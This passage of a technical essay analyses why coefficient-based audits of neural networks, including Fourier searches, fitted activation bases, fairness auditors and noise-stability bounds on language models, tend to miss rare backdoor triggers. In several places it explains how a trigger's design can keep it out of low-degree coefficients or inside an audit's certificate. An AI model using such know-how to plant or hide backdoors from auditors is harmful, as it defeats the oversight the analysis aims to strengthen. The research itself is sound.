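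The coefficients on the Hermite polynomials in u follow from one integration. Write Heⱼ for the degree-j polynomial without its square-root factor and γ for the Gaussian density. The derivative of Heⱼ₋₁·γ is −Heⱼ·γ, so for j ≥ 1

cⱼ = γ(5)·Heⱼ₋₁(5)/√(j!), with γ(5) ≈ 1.487·10⁻⁶.

| Degree j | Coefficient | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87·10⁻⁷ | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 1.49·10⁻⁶ | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 5.26·10⁻⁶ | 0.01% |
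| 3 | 1.46·10⁻⁵ | 0.07% |
| 4 | 3.34·10⁻⁵ | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1.86·10⁻⁴ | 12% |

Each coefficient is p times the average of its polynomial over T. The linear coefficient is about 5.19 times p, because u averages about 5.19 over T, and higher-degree polynomials grow faster. The coefficients peak at degree 8. Degrees up to 10 contain 44 per cent of the energy, and the rest is spread over a long tail of higher degrees, because polynomial approximations converge slowly when a function has a sharp jump.

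These figures assume that the basis includes the direction of u. If that direction weights 1,000 inputs equally and the auditor uses polynomials in the separate inputs instead, the linear coefficient splits into 1,000 coefficients of about 4.7·10⁻⁸ each. The energy at each degree stays the same.

### The level-k inequality

Up to degree 2, the Gaussian trigger has an energy of about 364·p² and the twenty-bit trigger 211·p². For uniform bits, a theorem guarantees that no trigger can do much better. Let T be any set of mass p, and let k be a whole number from 1 to 2·ln(1/p). Then the energy of its indicator up to degree k is at most

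p² · ((2e/k)·ln(1/p))ᵏ.

O'Donnell proves this level-k inequality. *Fourier level inequalities on the discrete cube via complex hypercontractivity* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound and range for the energy at degree exactly k. Lee proves a slightly weaker version that covers every positive degree. None of these results assumes anything about the shape of T.

The proof rests on hypercontractivity, which limits how unevenly a low-degree function can distribute its values. To measure unevenness, write ‖v‖ᵣ for the r-th root of the average of |v|ʳ. With r = 2 this is the root-mean-square value, and larger r gives more weight to rare, large values. For uniform bits, every function v of degree at most k satisfies

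‖v‖ᵣ ≤ (r − 1)^(k/2) · ‖v‖₂ for all r ≥ 2.

*Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* (De, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines hypercontractivity by an inequality of this form. The inequality follows from the more usual definition, which concerns how random noise affects a function.

For r = 4, for example, a random variable is called B-reasonable if its average fourth power is at most B times the square of its average square (Bun, 2022, *Intro to Hypercontractivity*). A fair ±1 bit has B = 1, but a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise needs B = 1/p. Bonami's lemma, which *Hypercontractivity Continued* (Bun, 2022) uses to introduce the noise version, gives B = 9ᵏ for any function of degree k on uniform bits. A good match for h would have to be close to zero almost everywhere and very large on a tiny set, and this bound prevents a low-degree function from being both.

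The level-k inequality now takes a few lines. Let v be the part of h up to degree k, and let W be its energy. The rest of h is orthogonal to v, so W = E[h·v]. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to other exponents, gives

W ≤ p^(1 − 1/r) · ‖v‖ᵣ,

because h equals 1 on a set of mass p. By hypercontractivity, ‖v‖ᵣ is at most (r − 1)^(k/2)·√W. Substituting this, dividing by √W and squaring leaves

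W ≤ p² · p^(−2/r) · (r − 1)ᵏ.

Setting r = 2·ln(1/p)/k turns the middle factor into eᵏ, and replacing r − 1 by r then gives the stated bound. Since r must be at least 2, this argument works for k up to ln(1/p). It also works when h varies within T, with an extra factor of A². De and colleagues list the same hypercontractive constant for Gaussian inputs as for uniform bits, so the bound also applies to the threshold trigger.

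O'Donnell uses noise to cover the full range of k. The noise keeps each bit of an input with probability 1/2 and otherwise redraws it at random. If the trigger fixes twenty bits, each one still matches with probability 3/4, so a random input from T stays in T with probability (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. O'Donnell's small-set expansion theorem limits this probability to p^(1/3), about 1 per cent, for every set of the same mass. The probability that a uniformly random input lies in T both before and after the noise is a weighted sum of the energies of h, with weight 2⁻ᵈ at degree d. The weights are largest at low degrees, so a set that inputs rarely stay in under noise cannot have much low-degree energy.

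The table compares the inequality with the two examples, in multiples of each trigger's own p².

| Up to degree | Twenty bits | Bound | Gaussian threshold | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 75 | 28 | 82 |
| 2 | 211 | 1,420 | 364 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 15,900 | 2,950 | 20,300 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 778,000 | 67,700 | 1,180,000 |
| all | 1,048,576 | | 3,490,000 | |

From degree 6 onwards the bound exceeds the total energy in both cases, so it no longer gives any information.

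### Triggers that come close to the bound

The bound has a sharper constant at degree 1, where the energy is at most 2p²·ln(1/p). The twenty-bit trigger reaches 72 per cent of this bound, and the Gaussian threshold reaches 89 per cent.

O'Donnell's explanation of the limit also shows which triggers approach it. Let v be the linear part of h and σ its root-mean-square value, so that σ² = E[h·v]. For a given v, E[h·v] is largest if T consists of the fraction p of inputs on which v is largest. Since v is a sum of independent terms, it behaves like a Gaussian if none of them dominates, and then reaches only about σ·√(2·ln(1/p)) on those inputs. So σ² is at most about p·σ·√(2·ln(1/p)), and dividing by σ and squaring gives the bound.

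A halfspace is the set of points where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, proved that every halfspace with mass at most 1/2 attains the degree-1 bound up to a constant factor. The twenty-bit trigger is such a halfspace because all twenty bits match exactly when the sum of the aᵢxᵢ exceeds 18. For higher k, they show that the inequality is tight up to a factor depending on k if the halfspace is rare enough and no single input has much influence on it. They also prove a partial converse, that any set whose degree-1 energy is within a constant factor of the maximum overlaps substantially with some halfspace.

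*On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (Yu, 2025) proves that, for sufficiently small p, Hamming balls attain the exact maximum degree-1 energy in the limit of many input bits. A Hamming ball contains all inputs that differ from a fixed pattern in at most a given number of bits. A backdoor that recognises a 1,000-bit pattern with up to 420 wrong bits has this form. Its threshold is about five standard deviations above the average number of matches, so its low-degree energies resemble those of the Gaussian trigger.

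Fixing m bits restricts the inputs to a subcube, whose energy is reasonably close to the bound at every low degree. A subcube has at least (m/k)ᵏ coefficients of degree k, each with energy p², where m = log₂(1/p). The bound therefore exceeds the subcube's energy by a factor of at most (2e·ln 2)ᵏ, or about 3.8ᵏ.

Other triggers stay far below the bound. Suppose 200 bits are divided into twenty groups of ten, and the trigger is that every group has parity +1. As before, the mass is 2⁻²⁰ and there are 2²⁰ coefficients of size 2⁻²⁰. But each bracket in the product now contains a parity of ten bits instead of one bit, so the only nonzero coefficient below degree 10 is the constant, which has energy p². If the payload is +1 for half of T and −1 for the other half, the constant vanishes too, so someone who designs a backdoor can keep it out of the low degrees altogether.

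### Inputs with unequal probabilities

The token examples violate the inequality for uniform bits. For one token, p = 10⁻⁴ and the bound at degree 1 would be 5·10⁻⁷, but the actual energy is 10⁻⁴. For three tokens, the bound at degree 3 would be 1.3·10⁻¹⁹, but the actual energy is 10⁻¹², eight million times larger.

The argument fails at the hypercontractivity step. *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (2023) shows why with the simplest case, the indicator of one rare input value. This function has degree 1, yet it is zero almost everywhere and comparatively large on a tiny set. Similarly, the standardised indicator ψ of a rare token has an average fourth power of about 10,000, while Bonami's lemma would bound it by 9 for a function of degree 1.

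Such a trigger is also more likely to survive noise than an equally rare trigger on uniform bits. If noise keeps each token with probability 1/2 and redraws it otherwise, a prompt with the three trigger tokens retains all of them with probability 1/8. For the trigger on uniform bits, small-set expansion limits this probability to at most p^(1/3), or one in ten thousand. The difference arises because noise has fewer chances to break a trigger made of a few rare conditions than one made of many common conditions.

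O'Donnell gives a general version in which λ is the smallest probability of any value of an input. For functions of degree k, the constant (r − 1)^(k/2) is multiplied by λ^(−k(1/2 − 1/r)), which is a factor of 10 per degree when r = 4 and λ = 10⁻⁴. The proof of the level-k inequality still works with the larger constant, but for three tokens and k = 3 it gives only W ≤ (r − 1)³·p. This bound is tightest at r = 2, where it becomes W ≤ p, which already follows from Parseval's identity.

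Mathematicians have recovered the stronger conclusion for global sets, in which fixing a few inputs never raises the probability of membership by much. *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (2019) shows that rare global sets have their energy at high degrees even when the bits are strongly biased. *Hypercontractivity on the symmetric group* (2020) proves a level inequality for global functions of permutations. The three-token trigger is far from global, because fixing one of its tokens raises the trigger's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸.

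Low-degree coefficients can hold most of a rare trigger's energy if a few unusual input values reveal it, but not if the trigger is a long combination of individually ordinary values.

### Energy within reach of a low-degree analysis

Analysts usually have to stop at a low degree because the number of coefficients grows quickly with degree. A function of 1,000 bits has 1,000 coefficients of degree 1, about 500,000 of degree 2 and 166 million of degree 3. Under uniform inputs, the trigger's energy in the coefficients up to a fixed degree k is of order p², apart from a power of ln(1/p), while its energy across the full spectrum is p.

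The logarithmic factor matters for moderately rare triggers. At p = 10⁻⁶, coefficients of degree 2 or less may hold as much as 0.14 per cent of the energy. At p = 10⁻¹², the limit is less than a hundred-millionth. Even if the cut-off rises slowly as triggers become rarer, the low degrees hold only a small share of the energy, since the bound up to degree ln(1/p)/8 is still below p^(3/2). Pfister and Reeves (2025), in *From Symmetry to Capacity*, use a rising cut-off to study error-correcting codes. They split a decoder's coefficients at a degree that grows with the logarithm of the code length, bound the low-degree group with a level-k inequality, and need a separate symmetry argument for the high-degree group.

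A trigger of forty fixed bits has a mass of 9.1·10⁻¹³, nearly equal to the 10⁻¹² of a trigger of three rare tokens. Nearly all the token trigger's energy is in one degree-3 coefficient of size 10⁻⁶, and the coefficients up to degree 2 contain only 0.03 per cent of it. The forty-bit trigger has 10,701 nonzero coefficients up to degree 3, each of size 9.1·10⁻¹³. Together they have an energy of 8.9·10⁻²¹, about a hundred-millionth of that trigger's total.

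## Measuring coefficients with samples, queries and cut-offs

The coefficients and energies calculated so far are exact averages over D. An auditor can only estimate them from a finite number of model runs, which imposes a further limit whatever basis the auditor uses.

### Samples that miss the trigger

Suppose the auditor draws N inputs independently from D and records the network's output on each. A single input lies outside T with probability 1 − p, so all N do with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. When all N lie outside T, f and g agree on the whole sample, so any statistic the auditor computes from the outputs is the same for both, whether it is a coefficient, an accuracy score or the output of a second neural network.

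For the trigger of twenty fixed bits, p = 2⁻²⁰. A sample of 100,000 inputs has a 9 per cent chance of containing the trigger, and a sample of a million has a 61 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs about 3.1 million inputs, or about 3/p for any small p.

The same reasoning gives a limit for every possible test. Suppose we apply a test to f and g, using the same sample and, if the test is randomised, the same random choices. The results can differ only if the sample contains a member of T, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probability of flagging f can therefore exceed the probability of flagging g by at most this amount. For example, if a test uses 100,000 samples and flags the honest network 1 per cent of the time, it flags the network with the twenty-bit backdoor at most about 10 per cent of the time. This limit holds even with faster computers and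 complete knowledge of g.

The argument depends on the inputs coming from D and the auditor seeing only outputs. An auditor may instead choose unusual inputs, or look inside the network, where activations can differ even when the outputs match.

### The cost of estimating a coefficient

The auditor estimates a coefficient by averaging f·φ over the sample. If f outputs only −1 or +1, then f² = 1 and the average of (f·φ)² is 1. The variance of f·φ is therefore 1 − f̂², and the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/√N.

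A backdoor that flips the label changes a parity coefficient by at most 2p. The standard error falls to 2p when the sample size N is about 1/(4p²). The table compares this N with the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once.

| Trigger mass p | Samples to meet the trigger | Samples for a standard error of 2p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 25 million |
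| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 250 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 2.5·10¹⁵ |

At 10,000 runs per second, 3 million samples take five minutes and 250 billion take more than nine months. Even then, the error in the auditor's estimate would be as large as the effect.

The figures in the last column are much larger because averaging dilutes the effect of rare triggered inputs. If a sample of a million inputs contains the trigger once, that input moves the estimate of each parity coefficient by two millionths, while the standard error is a thousandth. Someone who checked each of the million outputs and could recognise a wrong label would find the backdoor.

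Knowing the intended function g removes most of the difference, because the auditor can then average (f − g)·φ, which is zero except on triggered inputs. For a parity φ, the variance of this product is about 4p instead of 1, so the standard error is about 2√(p/N), which equals 2p when N = 1/p. The extra factor of about 1/p in the number of samples needed to estimate a coefficient therefore comes from the ordinary variation of g.

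Basis functions with large values also reduce the number of samples needed, because they can have larger coefficients. The trigger of three rare tokens has p = 10⁻¹², and if it flips a label, its coefficient on the matching basis function is about 2·10⁻⁶. The standard error falls to that size at N = 2.5·10¹¹, which is of the same order as 1/p. No choice of basis can reduce N substantially further, because a much smaller sample would probably not contain the trigger.

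Because such functions take very large values on a few inputs, an ordinary average can be badly wrong by chance. Koriche and Bounia instead use a median of means. They divide the sample into blocks, average each block and take the median of those averages. They prove that this estimate is reliable because the variance is at most 1, however large the basis function becomes. But if fewer than half the blocks contain the trigger, the median lies within the range of the averages from blocks without it. Each block therefore needs at least about 0.7/p inputs before the trigger can have much effect.

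### Bases fitted to data

Basis functions can also come from the network's own activations. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) asked how far one can change a trained network's parameters before its error rises noticeably. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, they approximated the error near the trained parameters by a quadratic function. Its curvature depends on a matrix whose entries are sums, over the training set, of products of pairs of features.

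In their example, the network computes Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x), so its features are 1, x and cos(x). The matrix contains the sums of 1, x, cos(x), x², x·cos(x) and cos²(x) over the training examples. Up to a constant factor, these sums are the inner products of the features when D is the training set. The matrix's eigenvectors give mutually orthogonal combinations of features, and a zero eigenvalue means that some combination of parameters does not affect the output on any training example.

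The authors then proposed doing the same for each layer, by multiplying the vector of the layer's activations by its own transpose, summing the result over the training data and finding the eigenvectors of this matrix. They hoped that each eigenvector would represent one independent feature, which individual neurons often fail to do.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a working method with two cuts. The first uses principal component analysis to find the orthogonal directions along which each layer's activations vary, drops those with almost no variance over the dataset, and rescales the others to variance 1. The second works backwards from the output, using the gradients on every data point to measure how strongly each remaining direction influences the next layer. It drops directions with almost no influence and scales the rest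 by their importance.

The method worked as intended on small networks. In an image classifier, it isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932 at this task, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The full network scored 0.946. The classifier needed only 25 connections between each pair of layers to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. In the language model GPT2-small, the first four directions mostly recorded a word's position in the text, and the others were hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form is not suitable for large language models.

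For rare behaviours, the cuts matter more than the interpretability of what survives. Suppose a feature has its own direction, with activation a on m of the N samples and 0 on the rest. Its variance is

a² · (m/N) · (1 − m/N).

With N = 100,000 and a = 5, an analyst who drops every direction with variance below 0.01 will drop a feature active in ten samples, because its variance is 0.0025. A feature must be active in about 40 samples to be kept. A feature active in no samples (m = 0) has zero variance, so any positive cut-off removes it. For the twenty-bit trigger, m = 0 about 91 per cent of the time at this sample size.

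The second cut-off applies nearly the same weighting again, because rescaling a surviving feature to variance 1 stretches its values but shrinks the gradients with respect to it by the same factor. If one unit of the original activation changes the next layer by s, the measured influence is about s·a·√(m/N), with a further factor of √(m/N) if the feature affects the next layer only while it is active. A rare feature can pass both cut-offs if its activation is very large or if it shares a direction with a common feature, but in the second case the common feature will dominate any description of that direction.

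Dropping a direction from the analyst's description leaves the backdoor in the network, and the usual checks on the description will not reveal the omission. Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, tested how many connections they could remove from GPT2-small before its average prediction error (the negative log-probability of the next word) rose by 0.1. Suppose removing a connection destroys a backdoor triggered by one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and the probability of the triggered word falls from almost 1 to 10⁻⁹. The error on triggered inputs rises by about 21, but the average rises by only 0.00002, about five thousand times less than the 0.1 limit.

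Other fitted bases also inherit the weighting. *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent* (Ma, Guo and Fattahi, 2022) uses the conjugate kernel, which records the inner product of activations near the end of the network for each pair of inputs. The paper follows three image classifiers through training. In a random orthonormal basis, the five leading coefficients stayed between about −0.04 and 0.06 and fluctuated without a clear pattern. In the basis of the trained network's kernel, the top five carried more energy and grew almost steadily until they levelled off. This basis therefore summarises the main effects of training well. However, a separate feature that is active with strength a in m inputs contributes only about a²m to the kernel's spectrum, so a rare feature ranks low.

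Reing and colleagues analyse patterns of neurons that are on or off. They set the function to zero on every pattern outside their data so that unnatural patterns don't influence the coefficients, but this also sets it to zero on any pattern that only a trigger produces. They also skip a neuron if its state is redundant given the neurons already selected. In their five-variable example, x₃ and x₄ agree on all the data and x₅ is always +1. If x₅ switched to −1 only when a trigger was present, data without the trigger would look exactly the same.

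The more recent method of Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon rotates a standard basis to suit a purpose, and it also takes its inner products under a chosen D. Rotation can concentrate energy in fewer coefficients, but it cannot add information about inputs missing from the sample.

### Searching for large coefficients with queries

A network with hundreds of input variables has far too many coefficients to estimate one at a time. In 1993 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour, building on work by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, showed how to find the large coefficients without estimating every one. Their method requires queries, so the auditor must be able to choose an input and read the network's output.

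The search divides the parities into those that contain x₁ and those that do not, and estimates the total energy of each group. It discards any group whose energy is too small to include a large coefficient. It then splits the parities in each remaining group by whether they contain x₂, and continues until each group consists of one parity. In the AND example, both groups at the first step have energy 1/2, so the search would keep both.

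The method works because the auditor can estimate the energy of a group without knowing its members' coefficients. Suppose the search has dealt with the first j inputs, and let φ be the part of the parity that it has fixed so far. Draw two independent settings u and u′ of the first j inputs and a single setting v of the others. Then

energy of the group = E[f(u, v)·φ(u) · f(u′, v)·φ(u′)].

This holds because averaging f(u, v)·φ(u) over u, with v fixed, gives a function of v whose coefficients are the coefficients in the group. By Parseval's identity, the average square of this function is the group's energy. The two independent draws u and u′ give an unbiased estimate of that square. The method needs queries because ordinary data rarely contain two inputs with the same v.

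Koriche and Bounia extend the search from parities to general product bases. The user sets a threshold θ. At each step the algorithm estimates a group's energy to within θ²/4 and keeps the group if the estimate is at least θ²/2. With high probability, this has the following consequences for a ±1 classifier:

- The search finds every coefficient of size θ or more, and returns none smaller than θ/2.
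- It returns at most 4/θ² terms, because each has an energy of at least θ²/4 and the total is 1.
- Every coefficient of the resulting sum is within θ of the true one, counting the omitted terms as zero.

The number of queries grows as 1/θ⁶, apart from a logarithmic factor and a factor for the number of features and their values. This is because there can be on the order of 1/θ² groups to examine at each step, and estimating each with an error of order θ² takes on the order of 1/θ⁴ samples. If the algorithm uses the same samples for all groups at a step, the rate improves to 1/θ⁴.

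For the twenty-bit trigger, suppose the intended function copies a further bit, g = x₂₁, and the trigger flips the label. Then f has a coefficient of 1 − 2p on x₂₁ and 1,048,575 other coefficients of size 2p (about 1.9·10⁻⁶). The search is guaranteed to find these smaller coefficients only if θ is at most 2p. If θ is above 4p, the search will almost certainly discard them all. With θ = 2p and a failure probability of 10 per cent, the formula for shared samples gives about 6·10²⁸ queries. In the paper's calibration tests, about 300 times fewer samples were enough, but that would still mean roughly 2·10²⁶ queries. A function of 21 bits has only 2,097,152 possible inputs, so the auditor could try them all instead.

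With more inputs, exhaustive testing becomes impossible, but random sampling still finds this trigger with about three million runs. The coefficient search compares badly with sampling even in the most favourable basis, because a label-flipping trigger cannot have a coefficient above 2√p, and at θ = 2√p the factor 1/θ⁴ is already 1/(16p²). These run counts are enough for a guarantee, and a cleverer algorithm might need fewer.

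The search does not aim its queries at the trigger. In each pair, (u, v) taken alone is an ordinary draw from D, and so is (u′, v). The estimates determine which groups the search examines next, but they do not change how likely any input is to be drawn. A search with Q queries therefore includes a triggered input with probability at most Q·p, which is less than 10 per cent for the twenty-bit trigger and 100,000 queries.

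Even when the search samples inputs that contain the trigger, averaging over all the samples hides their effect. In most of their tests, Koriche and Bounia set the accuracy parameter to 0.35 and used a hundredth of the prescribed number of samples. For explanations with three features, this gives θ ≈ 0.035. In the 21-bit example, these settings require about 2.1 billion queries, of which around 2,000 contain the trigger. The search would still report only x₂₁, because the backdoor's coefficients have a combined energy of about 4·10⁻⁶, far below the cut-off of about 6·10⁻⁴.

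One experiment shows the same thing with a much larger set of exceptions. The classifier's label was the parity of three hidden features, except that the researchers flipped it on a fixed, scattered 5 per cent of the inputs. The algorithm recovered the three features in all 600 runs. This is a success for summarising the classifier's main behaviour, and a simpler method that adds one feature at a time usually missed the parity. But an auditor looking for the exceptions would learn only that the three features do not fully determine the label.

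That remaining uncertainty can be measured, but it is small for a rare trigger. If the selected features determine g completely, two random inputs that agree on them receive different labels with probability at most about 2p, so the auditor needs on the order of 1/p pairs to see one disagreement.

Testing directly whether an input bit affects the output takes a similar number of queries. Haris and colleagues define the influence of a bit by how much flipping it changes the output, which equals the total energy of all parities containing the bit. For a ±1 classifier, influence is the probability that the flip changes the label. In the 21-bit example, bit x₁ has no influence under g and an influence of 2p under f. An auditor who believes that x₁ should be irrelevant can look for a single counterexample, which takes about half a million pairs, or about a million queries. Testing for a forbidden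 change therefore takes far fewer queries than measuring the coefficients that describe it, but it still takes about 1/p.

The search also has practical limits even without rare triggers. Koriche and Bounia's runs took tens of minutes with 20 features and five-feature explanations. With about 60 features, they took several hours, and the energy was spread so widely that no feature passed the algorithm's test for importance.

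### What the Active Fourier Auditor estimates

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, apply the same kind of search to auditing. Their program looks for coefficients above a threshold and uses them to estimate three properties of a classifier:

- **Robustness:** how often the label changes when random noise flips some of the input's features.
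- **Individual fairness:** how often two similar people receive different labels, with similarity defined by flipping a limited number of features.
- **Group fairness:** the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, also called statistical parity.

Each property is an average over D. For robustness, the noise keeps each bit with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and flips it otherwise. Under uniform inputs, the average product of the labels before and after the noise is the sum of all the energies, with those at degree k weighted by ρᵏ. Ajarra and colleagues equate this sum with the probability that the label changes, but that probability is (1 − sum)/2. Group fairness under uniform inputs is the absolute value of the coefficient on the sensitive feature that separates the groups.

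The auditor's average error for statistical parity ranged from 0.006 to 0.220 in tests on datasets about criminal reoffending, student performance and drug use. It was lower than the error of uniform random sampling for all nine combinations of dataset and model. With 1,000 samples from the reoffending data, the auditor's errors for robustness ranged from 0.016 to 0.139, also lower than those of random sampling.

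The theoretical guarantees are that the estimate is within ε of the true value with high probability. For group fairness, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², the usual rate for estimating a frequency. For the other two properties, Ajarra and colleagues report that it grows only as 1/ε, but their proof has a gap. They multiply every member of one set of samples by every member of another, then apply an inequality that requires independent terms, even though products that share a sample are not independent. If a coefficient is 0.5, for example, the error in its estimated square with N samples shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of samples needed still grows as 1/ε².

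Even at the faster rate, the guarantee would do little to help detect a rare trigger. A backdoor changes the robustness figure by at most 2p, because it can affect the figure only when the original input or the noisy one lies in T, and both follow D when the bits are uniform. For group fairness, Ajarra and colleagues prove that if two classifiers disagree with probability p, their statistical parities differ by at most p divided by the share of the smaller group. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a minority of 10 per cent, that is 0.00001. An audit with an error of 0.01 would correctly give practically the same result for the honest and the backdoored classifier.

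Ajarra and colleagues also prove a property they call manipulation-proofness, which addresses the concern that a company might alter its model without the auditor noticing that the audited property has changed. Their theorem covers only statistical parity, so it does not establish protection against backdoors. It shows that all classifiers with the same constant coefficient and the same coefficients on every set containing the sensitive feature have the same statistical parity. The owner can therefore change the other coefficients without making the audit's figure wrong.

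The theorem therefore describes changes that auditors can safely ignore, including some backdoors. One example is the classifier that copies x₂₁ but flips its label on the twenty-bit trigger, when the sensitive feature is x₂₂. Neither this classifier nor its honest version depends on x₂₂, so both have coefficient 0 on every set containing x₂₂. Their constant coefficients are also 0, because the flipped labels are +1 as often as −1. The two classifiers thus belong to the same manipulation-proof class. The certificate that both groups receive favourable decisions equally often remains valid, but it does not restrict what the trigger does.

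### High-degree energy in language models

Haris and colleagues use noise stability to try to bound a transformer's energy at high degrees without finding individual coefficients. They take a Gaussian input X and a noisy copy Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is fresh noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The stability of f is the average of f(X)·f(Y), in which energy at degree k again has weight ρᵏ.

A high stability leaves little energy for high degrees, because noise suppresses these most. Energy below degree k counts at most fully, and energy at degree k or above counts at most with weight ρᵏ. If the stability is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the total energy, the fraction at degree k or above is therefore at most

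δ/(1 − ρᵏ).

For example, if ρ = 0.9 and the stability is 99 per cent of the total energy, the energy at degree 15 or higher is at most about 1.3 per cent of that total.

Haris and colleagues used this approach on four language models with inputs of 256 tokens. The table gives their bounds on the energy from about degree 15 upwards and the bounds they got from average sensitivity, an older measure that sums the influences of the individual inputs.

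| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

It is unclear whether these numbers are fractions or percentages. The table's caption refers to a percentage of the weight, but the earlier definition in the same work uses fractions, so GPT-2's figure could mean 0.05 per cent or 0.0005 per cent. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, but the models take discrete tokens, so for real text the numbers are predictions rather than proven limits.

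On either reading, the models look very simple on average. Haris and colleagues found further evidence of this when they measured the influence of each token position. Only five to ten of the 256 positions had at least a tenth of the total influence they used for comparison. However, even if all but ε of a model's energy is simple, the model can still have a hidden behaviour on a sizeable set of inputs.

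Suppose a ±1 classifier g has all its energy at low degrees, and a backdoored classifier f differs from g only by flipping its label on a set T of mass p. The average squared difference between f and g is then 4p. The low-degree part of f is the closest low-degree function to f, so its squared error is also at most 4p. This error equals the high-degree energy of f. If p is at most ε/4, the backdoored classifier therefore has high-degree energy of at most ε. This holds whichever inputs are in T and however harmful the changed labels are.

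If g already has some high-degree energy t, the guarantee covers only smaller triggers. By the triangle inequality, f satisfies the bound whenever √t + 2√p ≤ √ε. With ε = 0.02 and t = 0.005, this holds for any trigger of mass up to 0.00125, or one input in 800. With t = 0, the limit is one in 200. f can also satisfy the bound with a larger trigger if much of the trigger's own energy is at low degrees.

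If GPT-2's bound of 0.0005 applied to a ±1 classifier, it would allow any trigger that occurs on at most one input in 8,000. If the figure is a percentage, the limit is one in 800,000. The twenty-bit trigger occurs on about one input in a million, so even this stricter bound allows it. The trigger adds at most 3.8·10⁻⁶ of high-degree energy to a simple classifier, and the bound is 5·10⁻⁶.

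## Changing the distribution or the kind of coefficient

The limits described so far all follow from weighting each input by its probability under D. An auditor can instead choose a different input distribution or compute a different kind of coefficient. Several such changes make a rare trigger prominent, but each requires knowing something about the trigger or the behaviour beforehand.

### Reweighting the inputs

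A change of measure replaces D by another input distribution D′. Let R be the largest ratio D′(x)/D(x) over all inputs x. The trigger mass under D′ is then

p′ = Σ D′(x) ≤ R · Σ D(x) = R·p,

where both sums run over the inputs in T. The earlier bounds hold for every input distribution, so the energy of h under D′ is at most p′A², and hence at most R·p·A². The auditor also needs a new basis, because functions that are orthonormal under D are generally not orthonormal under D′.

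To raise a trigger mass from 10⁻⁶ to 1/2, R must be at least 500,000. Because the probabilities under D′ add up to 1, the inputs that become at least 500,000 times likelier have a combined probability of at most two in a million under D. D′ therefore has to single out a tiny set of inputs that overlaps with T.

Knowing part of the trigger helps the auditor. Suppose the trigger is a setting of twenty fair bits and the auditor knows ten of them. Fixing those ten at the right values gives R = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the trigger mass rises from about one in a million to one in 1,024. The auditor then needs about 3,100 inputs, instead of 3.1 million, for a 95 per cent chance of sampling the trigger. If the backdoor flips a label, its largest parity coefficients grow from 1.9·10⁻⁶ to about 0.002.

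An auditor who knows which ten bits matter, but not their values, has to try all 1,024 settings. The trigger mass is 0 in 1,023 of them. At about 3,100 inputs per setting, the search takes about 3.1 million runs, the same number as sampling from D.

A more cautious D′ makes each of the twenty bits match the auditor's guess with probability 0.9. If all the guesses are right, the trigger mass is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. With three wrong guesses it is 0.017 per cent, which is 175 times the mass under D. Random guessing typically gets ten bits wrong, which makes the trigger mass 3.5·10⁻¹¹, about 27,000 times smaller than under D. No D′ avoids this trade-off. The probabilities of the 2²⁰ possible settings under D′ add up to 1, so if every setting is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected trigger mass is 2⁻²⁰ whatever D′ is.

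Records of actual use can supply the missing information. At the hypothetical bank that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, an auditor could collect the profiles of borrowers who unexpectedly received loans. The trigger would be far more common in these profiles than in the bank's test data.

### Masking parts of one prompt

Some methods study a single prompt instead of a distribution of prompts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, and replaces some of them with a mask token. Each pattern of kept and masked parts is one input, so the model's output becomes a function of n bits. This output is a logit for classifiers and, for generated text, a measure of how likely the model still is to produce its original reply.

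If the masks are uniformly random, each part is kept with probability 1/2. A three-part trigger in the prompt therefore stays intact in one mask out of 8, however rare it is in ordinary text. The trigger's indicator has eight coefficients of size 1/8. A backdoor that shifts the log-odds of a reply by A = 20 when all three parts are present adds eight coefficients of size 2.5, with a total energy of 50. If the prompt lacks one of the parts, masking cannot add it, and h contributes nothing.

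SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and finds them in three steps:

1. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 groups and reveal only the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift flips the signs of some coefficients, and the pattern of flips identifies which parts a coefficient combines. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the parts even when smaller coefficients obscure some signs.
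3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from two other groupings of the same kind, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, and repeats the process.

SPEX handled inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for measuring interactions managed about 20. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs under random masks up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each part separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

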